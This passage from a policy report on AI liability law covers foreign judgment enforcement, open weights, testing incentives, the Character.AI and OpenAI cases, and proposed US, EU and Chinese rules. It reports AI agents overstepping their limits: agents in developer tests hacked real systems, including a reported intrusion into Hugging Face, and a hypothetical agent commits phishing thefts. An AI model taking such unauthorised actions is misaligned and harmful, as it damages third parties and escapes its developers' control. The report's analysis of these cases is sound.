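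- **In China**, courts require a treaty or reciprocity. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, citing the helicopter case. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court lets judges refuse the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss.
- **In the EU**, national law mostly decides. Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensation in a California judgment in 1992 but refused the punitive damages.

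An international convention on enforcing foreign court judgments has applied in the EU since 2023. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and China had not joined by 2025. Even among members, it covers judgments on injury claims mainly when the harmful act took place in the country where the court ruled, which would often exclude judgments about a model trained elsewhere.

Suppose a Texas jury awards $1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages against a Chinese developer with no American assets. If the victim has a 50% chance of enforcing the compensation in China and no chance of enforcing the punitive damages, the developer would pay $500,000 on average. An American developer with enough money would pay the full $6 million.

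The threat of losing access to a market can bring a foreign company to court even when a judgment against it can't be enforced. Taishan, a Chinese manufacturer, at first ignored American suits over plasterboard that gave off corrosive gases in people's homes. In 2014 a federal judge banned it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. It returned to court the next year and in 2019 agreed to pay $248 million. An AI developer that earns a lot from foreign subscribers has the same reason to come to court.

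### Models that anyone can download

Releasing model weights openly removes much of this leverage. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. A developer that gives them away may have no customers, staff or revenue in the country where someone gets hurt, so that country's courts have a weaker claim to jurisdiction and fewer ways to put pressure on the developer. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data after the company said that European law didn't apply to it. The order could affect DeepSeek's app, but not the copies of its models already on other people's computers.

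Victims would then have to rely on the deployer. A bank in Milan that runs a downloaded Chinese model is easy to sue and can pay, so it has a reason to test the model and restrict what it can do. The developer feels this pressure only if cautious deployers choose other models and it cares about losing them. A government worried about foreign competition can at least apply the same rule to deployers whatever model they use, so that they can't avoid liability by choosing a free foreign one. That does nothing about a thief who runs the model at home, because victims may never identify the thief, who probably couldn't pay them anyway.

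## How liability affects testing, disclosure and safeguards at AI companies

The threat of a lawsuit gives AI developers reasons both to test their models and to avoid testing them. Testing can prevent accidents, and the results can help a developer prove that it took reasonable care. But the results can also prove that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides make arguments about the company's safety testing. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

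### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from looking for new dangers and from telling anyone what they find. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look, since bad test results can alarm customers. Liability gives them more reason not to, because the results can help a victim prove that the product caused the injury. The results can also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages.

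Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new agent has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A $2 million test would reliably find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. Without test results, the victims would have a 20% chance of winning in court. If the developer found the flaw and released the agent anyway, its test report would make the victims almost certain to win.

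| Developer's choice | Its expected cost | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $4 million | $20 million |
| Test, and fix the flaw if there is one | $8 million | $8 million |

A developer that considered only these costs would skip the test. If the flaw exists, a developer that knows about it would spend $30 million, while one that doesn't would face only $20 million in expected damages. This result depends on the victims having a weak case without the report. If their chance of winning without it were above 40%, the developer would test. Developers are therefore most tempted to skip testing when harms are hard to prove, such as thefts by an agent that nobody can identify.

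Other industries have the same problem, but regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer goods can demand tests or reports. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face too little pressure of this kind to test or report, although California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety protocols. He also thinks ignorance is more harmful in AI, because the companies hold most of the expertise and the newest models, and the worst risks are still poorly understood.

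The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with data breaches. Lawyers often told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, because victims' lawyers might obtain the documents. This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits can suppress useful findings. But it concerns investigations after a breach, when a suit is already likely, so the effect on routine testing of AI systems before release could be smaller.

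### Negligence or strict liability?

Strict liability should reduce the problem in one way, because a developer that must pay damages however careful it was gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. In the example, if victims no longer had to prove fault, their chance of winning without the report might rise above 40%, in which case the developer would test.

Ramakrishnan replies that this would solve part of the problem at most, because juries would still award punitive damages, and probably more for pain and suffering, against a company that knew of the danger. Strict liability also makes evidence about the cause of an injury more damaging to the company, because victims who have that evidence need little else to win.

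His example is a developer deciding how to release a model that could help hackers. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a hacker used it. If it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, which is the more dangerous choice. A court could treat that choice as careless under negligence, but the reason for it makes no difference under strict liability. A company's lawyers can also tell its managers that good testing will help defend against a negligence claim, but that argument is weaker under strict liability.

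The better rule therefore depends on what the victim finds hard to prove. Strict liability helps when it is clear whose AI agent caused the harm but not whether the developer was careful. Negligence may work better when nobody can tell whose agent it was.

A negligence rule also gives victims' lawyers more reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan cites a study which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start some car recalls. He doubts that courts should make victims prove carelessness merely so that the public learns more, and notes that the possibility of punitive damages already gives victims' lawyers a reason to look for carelessness.

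### How the law can reward investigation

Courts can reject ignorance as an excuse. In a 1973 asbestos case, a U.S. federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its products. This rule helps victims most when other researchers have already found the danger. If nobody has run the relevant test, the victim has to show what it would have revealed.

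Legislatures could also make it more expensive for a developer not to look for harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a case and did not make a reasonable effort to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, tripling the damages for an untested agent would raise the expected cost of not testing to $12 million, so the developer would test. He also suggests extra damages for developers that hired no independent auditors, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. A developer could also owe extra if it omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. All of these penalties depend on a victim winning a case, so they do little about harm that nobody traces to a developer.

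Another approach is to protect companies that report problems or fix them. American pilots have been able to report safety lapses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report. But confidentiality has a drawback. When the FDA kept reports of medical device problems out of its public database, those reports didn't lead to lawsuits.

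US courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it had been careless. But in 1974 California's highest court ruled that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, reasoning that a mass producer wouldn't forgo improvements and risk many more accidents just to keep evidence from a jury. Adam Raine's parents may therefore be able to cite OpenAI's later safeguards to support their product liability claim.

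Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic than Ramakrishnan about written records. They argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability, and that voluntary standards can carry legal weight because courts ask what was reasonable. They use aviation software as a model, which developers have to document throughout its life and regulators can audit. Because this record-keeping is required, the example supports compulsory documentation more than voluntary documentation. Even compulsory procedures can fail, and Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where companies followed formal procedures and still overlooked uncomfortable facts.

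Independent auditors could help if the developer doesn't choose what they examine. OpenAI made that choice itself after the Hugging Face incident. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability law would fully solve the problem and governments must require investigation before harm occurs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had hacked real systems, although OpenAI did so only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. As Ramakrishnan would expect, the states suing OpenAI now cite its disclosure against it. They also cite warnings from whistleblowers, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

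### Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. On the day she sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company also added a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. Features like these take more than a day to build, so the company probably began work on them before Garcia sued and may have been expecting a lawsuit.

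Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. Within days, the company announced parental controls and a separate model for teenagers that was meant to avoid romantic conversations (TechRadar, *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*). The Texas attorney general opened an investigation the same week.

The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. It also promised to introduce age checks and, according to MLex (2025), to fund a non-profit safety laboratory. The restrictions were probably expensive, since the company had recently started selling advertisements and was giving up much of its contact with young users.

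The lawsuits were one of several pressures on Character.AI that autumn. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the ban partly to questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was investigating seven companies' chatbots. Journalists had just found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. Two weeks before the ban, California had also passed a law on companion chatbots that requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and lets injured people sue. Character.AI's ban went further than this law, which didn't require companies to exclude minors.

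Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that it left in place the features that encourage emotional dependence, which also affect adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would check ages.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled Garcia's suit and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The ban on open-ended chats came ten weeks earlier, so the settlement didn't cause it, though the company may have wanted to improve its position before negotiating. Undisclosed terms weaken the settlement's effect on other developers, which can't see how much the companies paid.

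Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Lawsuits were probably not the main cause. In 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) also emphasises these operating costs.

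Character.AI's bankruptcy has put its safeguards at risk. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026).

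Ramakrishnan warns that a developer close to bankruptcy may also take bigger risks. Suppose it has $5 billion and expects to owe victims $8 billion. Its owners end up with nothing if it is cautious, but if it rushes out a model with a 30% chance of earning $10 billion, they have a 30% chance of keeping $7 billion, while other people bear most of the added danger. Character.AI cut its staff and switched to cheaper models, but the reported figures don't show whether its safety work suffered.

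### OpenAI after Raine

OpenAI began announcing new safeguards for ChatGPT on the day Adam Raine's parents sued.

| Date | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues | Admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and says parental controls are coming |
| 2 September 2025 | Continuing press coverage | Promises parental controls within a month and says it will send conversations showing acute distress to more careful models |
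| 16 September 2025 | Adam's father testifies in the Senate, five days after the FTC opens its inquiry | Announces a system to predict users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | Launches parental controls, including alerts when a teenager may be in danger |
| 27 October 2025 | California has just passed its chatbot law | Reports better responses to users in distress |
| 20 January 2026 | More families have sued, and the California law is in force | Begins introducing age prediction |

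The lawsuit probably sped up the parental controls, which OpenAI launched less than five weeks after the parents sued. But OpenAI had begun some of the work before the suit. It withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and on 4 August it promised to get better at recognising distress. The suit also created much of the publicity, so the effect of possible damages can't be separated from the effect of bad press.

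In the autumn of 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children, Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters. Press coverage and regulators may therefore be enough to produce similar changes. The comparison is rough, however, because families and states were already suing Meta over the effects of social media on children.

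In its October report, OpenAI said that its latest model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured the model's answers, not whether users were harmed. It also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, showed explicit signs of planning suicide. OpenAI published that figure while defending the Raine suit, so the threat of liability doesn't always stop companies from disclosing such information. A company accused of carelessness also has a reason to publicise its improvements.

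Age prediction and crisis responses could make future suits less likely, but they don't end claims over earlier deaths, such as those in the coordinated California suits.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests after the intrusion. The expectation of lawsuits could have contributed, since lawyers were already discussing OpenAI's liability in July and state officials were pressuring the company in August. LASST's suit can't explain the response, because LASST sued a month after OpenAI published its technical report.

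OpenAI would have wanted better isolation even if nobody could sue, because its agents had disrupted its own systems. The incident had also embarrassed OpenAI, which sells agents to businesses. These motives seem at least as strong as the incentive created by the small expected damages from a suit by Hugging Face.

LASST's suit and Iowa's separate claim over agent testing could still influence what OpenAI does next. Stopping more tests after a warning would be a useful sign of that influence, because it delays research, and that is much more expensive than announcing a new policy.

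### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about serious risks. Microsoft warned in its annual report for 2023 that failures of its AI could bring legal liability and damage its brand. Anthropic went further in its prospectus, warning of catastrophes too large to insure.

Companies' warnings to investors about liability are weak evidence about safety spending. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. A warning doesn't mean that managers expect to pay damages or have changed their testing.

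The amounts in a company's accounts are more informative. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If a developer recorded a large loss for accidents caused by its AI agents, investors would see that liability had become a real cost. Anthropic's settlement with authors doesn't show this, because it was about copyright.

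### The missing figures on safety spending

No leading developer appears to publish regular figures for safety spending that researchers could use to test whether liability raises that spending. Even the detailed figures from Character.AI's bankruptcy cover computing and pay but don't list a separate amount for safety.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI. The states now suing OpenAI say it broke its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and they cite this as evidence that it misled the public. Other developers may conclude that publishing a target is risky, which is the same problem Ramakrishnan identified.

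A proper test would compare developers that faced many suits with those that faced few, using several years of safety spending figures from before and after the suits and the same definition of safety throughout. Safety spending is hard to define because training that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files makes it both safer and more useful. Researchers would also need separate amounts for chatbot safeguards and agent testing, because the total would not change if a developer moved money from isolating its agents to age checks.

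The chatbot suits have plausibly shifted attention towards harms to consumers. Nearly all the private plaintiffs are users or their families. Parents, journalists and juries can easily understand the safeguards that followed, but they cannot see whether a company has isolated its test environment better.

But there is no good evidence that the suits have taken money away from agent testing. Developers' budgets have grown quickly, so they could have spent more on both protecting teenagers and testing agents. Building parental controls also takes different skills from containing a hacking agent. OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 despite the warnings, nine months after launching parental controls. It could have done so out of haste or a misunderstanding of the danger, even if it had spent nothing on protecting teenagers.

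## Proposed liability rules for AI

The Trump administration and some of its critics both want liability to make AI developers more careful, but they disagree about whether this requires new laws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak and that few precedents show who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

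None of the proposals in this section had become law by early December 2026. They are meant to remove different obstacles for victims, so a bill that would help someone injured by an AI agent running a ventilation system may do nothing for a company that an agent has hacked.

### Making AI a product

The broadest U.S. federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would create a federal claim against a developer that carelessly designed an AI system, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. A developer would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken every possible care.

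The bill defines a system's design to include its testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so an agent's developer could hardly argue that it never designed the behaviour that caused the harm. The bill also counts financial loss as harm, which would let Weil's phishing victims claim, although ordinary American negligence law mostly excludes them.

In a claim over careless design, victims would still have to describe a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one was manifestly unreasonable. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. A system that broke a safety law would be defective, while compliance would help the developer without ruling out liability. Developers could defend against a failure-to-warn claim by showing that the risk was obvious, and against strict liability by showing that a deployer's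 unexpected changes were the sole cause of the harm.

The bill would do little about accidents during internal tests, because both the alternative design requirement and the strict liability claim refer to the time of sale or distribution. Hugging Face might also be unable to sue because it is a company. The bill defines a claimant broadly enough to include companies, but its list of those who may sue contains only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

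Successful plaintiffs could recover damages and reasonable legal fees, and could ask for an injunction. Recovering fees would help people with small losses find lawyers. A lawyer who could earn at most $24,000 from a shop owner's $60,000 claim might take the case if the developer had to pay the full cost of winning it. Contracts could not waive these rights, and states could pass stronger protections.

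Under the bill, a deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the latter case, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. A bank running a model downloaded from a foreign developer would bear that risk, which gives it a reason to choose a developer that victims can sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also apply to new suits over harms that occurred before it was enacted. That would compensate more people, but it wouldn't change the precautions developers took before those harms occurred.

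The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a similar bill for states to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat an advanced AI model as a product, even when the developer supplies it as a service, and the developer as its manufacturer. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. It could not use the model's autonomy as a defense or make a deployer reimburse it.

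The institute's bill lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including independent testing before release, testing of human controls under realistic conditions, and retesting after major changes. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These rules address the temptation to avoid testing, because a missing test would count against the developer just as a bad result would. But the bill would not change state product liability law, including its limits on claims for purely financial loss.

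### Hacking by agents

The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring such a charge over the recent hacks as the law stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, thinks that a developer whose agents have already hacked someone can no longer claim it didn't know they could do so. But knowing that an agent can hack is different from knowing that it is hacking a particular company, so Bailey's reading seems safer.

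Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. They announced it on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. The most detailed account comes from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It describes two triggers:

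- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both would face criminal penalties and civil claims, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Every leading developer tests how well its models can hack, so knowledge should be easy to prove. Most disputes would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which makes the rule for developers close to a negligence standard.

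The bill could help Hugging Face more than any other American proposal. Existing law lets some victims sue for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, but it excludes claims over the negligent design of software. Congress would have to change that exclusion for the new developer liability to work in private suits. If it did, and Hugging Face's chance of recovering its $2 million rose from 20% to 60%, OpenAI's expected liability would rise from $400,000 to $1.2 million.

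That is still small compared with the cost of delaying an important model. The criminal penalties could have a larger effect. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison, a threat that works even if the company can't pay damages. The threat could also make managers too cautious. They might cancel tests of a model's hacking ability that would have revealed a danger, although the words "should have known" would make ignorance a poor defence.

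At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also saw a role for existing state tort law and warned that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases.

A third federal proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, is a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Representative Lori Trahan published it on 7 October. It concerns harm caused by developers' agents, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

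### Liability where a person would be liable

State bills in California, New York and Rhode Island would make an AI's developer liable for the AI's conduct if a person who did the same thing would be liable. This solves the main problem with treating an AI agent as an employee, which is that an AI agent can't legally commit a tort.

The version introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make the developer strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the model, if the model's conduct would have been negligent, an intentional tort or a crime for a human. This would apply only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the conduct. In Weil's phishing example, the victims would have to prove that the agent stole their identities, but not that the developer was negligent.

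If an agent that controlled a building's ventilation did what a reasonable building manager would have done and a tenant was still hurt, the developer would owe nothing. The developer would therefore have a reason to make its agents about as careful as people, but less reason to make them more careful than that, even if doing so was cheap. Courts would also have to decide what counts as reasonable for an agent that does things no person can, such as checking a million accounts in an hour.

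### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a second model bill for states. It would apply the strict liability rule for dangerous activities to advanced AI by statute, so victims wouldn't have to persuade a judge that developing AI belongs in the same category as using explosives.

The rule would apply only if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, only companies that train or control general-purpose models above a very high threshold of computing power would be liable. Deployers, users, universities and start-ups would be exempt.

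Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own. Victims could sue individually or as a group, within six years of discovering the injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

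High thresholds keep small accidents out of the scheme, but they also create a sudden jump in liability. A developer whose agents killed 90 people in a year would face only ordinary tort law, while one whose agents killed 100 would be strictly liable. Most developers also couldn't pay for a disaster far above the threshold. The ARCH Act is therefore most effective for harms that are large enough to qualify but small enough for the developer or its insurers to pay for.

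### Immunity in exchange for disclosure or certification

Other proposals would reduce liability for developers who do something legislators want. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from suits over errors made when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications, PYMNTS reports. According to the U.S. Senate text, the bill would preempt state claims covered by this immunity, but not claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

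If developers could avoid liability by publishing information about their models, a patient could still sue the doctor who used one. Doctors would then have a reason to read the information and pay more for a reliable model, just as malpractice liability seems to have increased demand for safer medical devices. This works only if doctors can judge a model's reliability from it. A developer could also disclose a known weakness instead of fixing it, and would face no claim over the errors that followed.

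An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, used thresholds much like those in the ARCH Act for the opposite purpose. It would have shielded developers that had published safety reports from liability for a catastrophe, even if they had been careless, as long as they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill.

Certification requires more of a developer than disclosure does. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposed a voluntary system in which the government would license private bodies to set standards and inspect developers. Developers that passed would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. If a private body did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. Developers would therefore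 have a reason not to choose the most lenient inspector. California's SB 813 (2025) would have let developers use certification as a defence in injury suits, but it stalled in the state senate.

The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for more research on combining liability with incentives of this kind. The two depend on each other, because a developer that expects to pay little in damages gains little from immunity. Immunity also removes the developer's financial reason to take any precaution that the certifier doesn't require. A certificate that only made carelessness harder to prove would weaken that reason less.

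### What happens to the American bills in 2027

Federal bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill would then have to reintroduce them, and Durbin is retiring. The two-year legislative sessions in California and New York end in 2026.

Democrats won the November 2026 midterms and will have more influence over which bills get a vote. Two proposals from before the election give some idea of their plans. One is Trahan's CLAIM Act. The other is a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Senate negotiations over a duty of care could also continue, though the override of state AI laws that Stan described might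 cover the new state liability rules.

A liability bill has a better chance of passing than most AI regulation because some Republicans support liability. Senator Hawley has sponsored two of the bills, and administration officials have endorsed liability in principle. But the officials were endorsing existing law, so President Trump might still veto a new statute.

### Proposals in Europe and China

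After the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, the law professor Andrea Bertolini proposed a stricter replacement in a July 2025 study for the European Parliament. Bertolini thinks rules that only make carelessness easier to prove would still leave victims with expensive and uncertain cases. Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The operator could then recover money from others that contributed to the harm.

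In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for something similar, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Making a single company responsible would make it much easier to sue, but the developer would have an incentive to spend on safety only if the operator could recover the cost from the developer or chose a safer supplier. By autumn 2026 the Commission had not proposed a new directive.

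Chinese scholars have drafted complete AI laws to influence the government. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law in 2023. Under its liability rule, a developer, provider or user of AI that harmed someone would have to pay unless it could prove that it was not at fault, whereas the current default is that the injured person must prove fault.

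The model law would exempt people who provide free, open-source code from liability if they clearly explain its functions and security risks. It would also allow reduced liability for open-source models with proper safety management. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions contain a similar exemption for open-source code but require victims to prove fault, so to date the court has followed the model law more closely on protecting developers than on helping victims.

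### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil has made the most detailed argument for strict liability for advanced AI. It has five steps:

1. Advanced AI puts people at risk who have no contract with the developer and can't protect themselves by choosing a different product.
2. Developers know more about their models than anyone else and can do the most to make them safer.
3. Negligence law will overlook some of what they could do, such as researching new safety techniques or not releasing a model.
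4. Some danger will remain even if developers do everything a court would require.
5. Developers should therefore pay for the harm their models cause regardless of care, with insurance and punitive damages covering harms too large for them to pay.

Ramakrishnan largely accepts the first two steps and disputes the third, arguing that courts can treat a reckless release as careless. The fourth step is harder to judge. Weil favours liability partly because it doesn't require experts to agree on how dangerous AI is. But to classify AI development as abnormally dangerous, a judge has to find that a high risk remains despite reasonable care, which is what the experts disagree about. A statute such as the ARCH Act avoids this difficulty because it applies only after a catastrophe.

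Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues from the same uncertainty that it is too early for courts to decide who should pay, because social norms about AI are still forming. He also argues that different rules in each state would hold back innovation. Weil replies that disagreement about how harmful AI will be is a reason to use liability, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless will owe almost nothing. While courts wait, victims bear the losses.

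**Benefits that developers don't receive.** Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that strict liability could block releases whose benefits go mostly to outsiders. Grants would address this problem better than reduced liability, which helps developers most when their models cause the most expected harm. Suppose two models each bring outsiders $20 million of benefits, but one causes $2 million of expected harm and the other $40 million. Freeing both developers from liability is worth 20 times as much to the developer of the more harmful model. A $20 million grant to each would reward the benefits equally and leave both with a reason to reduce harm.

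Ramakrishnan points out that a subsidised developer might still disable particular abilities, and grants don't solve this problem. A government could pay according to how much people benefit from each ability, but it would struggle to measure that. Strict liability therefore looks most attractive where an ability has few outside benefits, or where the harms are large enough to outweigh those benefits.

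Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from claims over customers' misuse because the customer chose to do harm and the developer often can't tell a criminal's request from a legitimate one. A similar concern underlies the White House's recommendation on unlawful use by third parties, which Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026) examines. But LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators in 2023 that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse.

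Thieves rarely have enough money to pay their victims, so somebody else bears the loss. Developers can reduce misuse by monitoring accounts and refusing suspicious requests, and full immunity would remove one reason to do so. But strict liability would also charge them for crimes that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. A sensible compromise is to apply negligence to misuse and keep strict liability for harmful acts that no user intended. The Rhode Island bill takes this approach. It would cover both the phishing example and the Hugging Face intrusion, if courts treated a developer's own test as use of the model in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI might then have a defence because the bill excludes harm that the user could have foreseen.

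**Smaller developers and open models.** Frazier worries that liability would hurt small companies most. A rule that applied only to developers of the largest models would remove some of this concern, because it would exempt start-ups that build on those models. The institute's ARCH Act has a computing threshold for models, but its product liability bill also covers anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a sufficiently capable model, which could include a small company that has adapted one.

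Where strict liability does apply, it is harder on small developers than on large ones. In the report's first illustration, $10 million of safety spending reduces expected harm from $80 million to $20 million. A developer with a hundredth of the customers would have $800,000 of expected harm, and the same precaution would remove only $600,000 of it. It would therefore skip the precaution and expect to pay $800,000 in damages, while the large developer would pay $300,000 in safety spending and expected damages for the same number of customers. Frazier is right that this favours large companies. Weil can answer that the small developer's model is more dangerous, and that exempting it would make its victims subsidise it. Sharing safety tools would help more than an exemption, because it would reduce the fixed cost of safety.

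Open-source developers may earn nothing from the people who use their models, so five years of liability for other people's versions could persuade many of them not to publish. The rule may be intended to have that effect for dangerous models, but Ramakrishnan warned that a developer might also publish its weights to make its responsibility harder to prove.

Ball and Frazier doubt that generalist judges and juries should decide how AI companies ought to behave. Strict liability partly addresses this concern, because a court doesn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable. The court still has to decide what caused the injury and how much to award in damages, and under the Rhode Island bill it would also have to judge the AI agent's conduct.

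Easier cases can also lead to more lawsuits. Suppose 20 of 100 victims sue under negligence and each case costs $500,000 in legal fees, for a total of $10 million. Under strict liability, 60 might sue at $200,000 each, for a total of $12 million. The extra $2 million is justified only if strict liability prevents more than $2 million of additional harm. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability therefore apply to Weil's proposal too, though less strongly where victims are strangers and there is little regulation.

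### What each rule would do to testing

The table applies each type of rule to the earlier example of an agent with a 20% chance of a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. Testing and any repair would cost $8 million on average, so the developer would test only if skipping the tests would expose it to more than that in expected damages. The victims' chances of winning are assumptions, and all the victims can identify the developer.

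| Type of rule | Victims' chance of winning without a test report | Expected damages if the developer doesn't test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence as it stands | 20% | $4 million | No |
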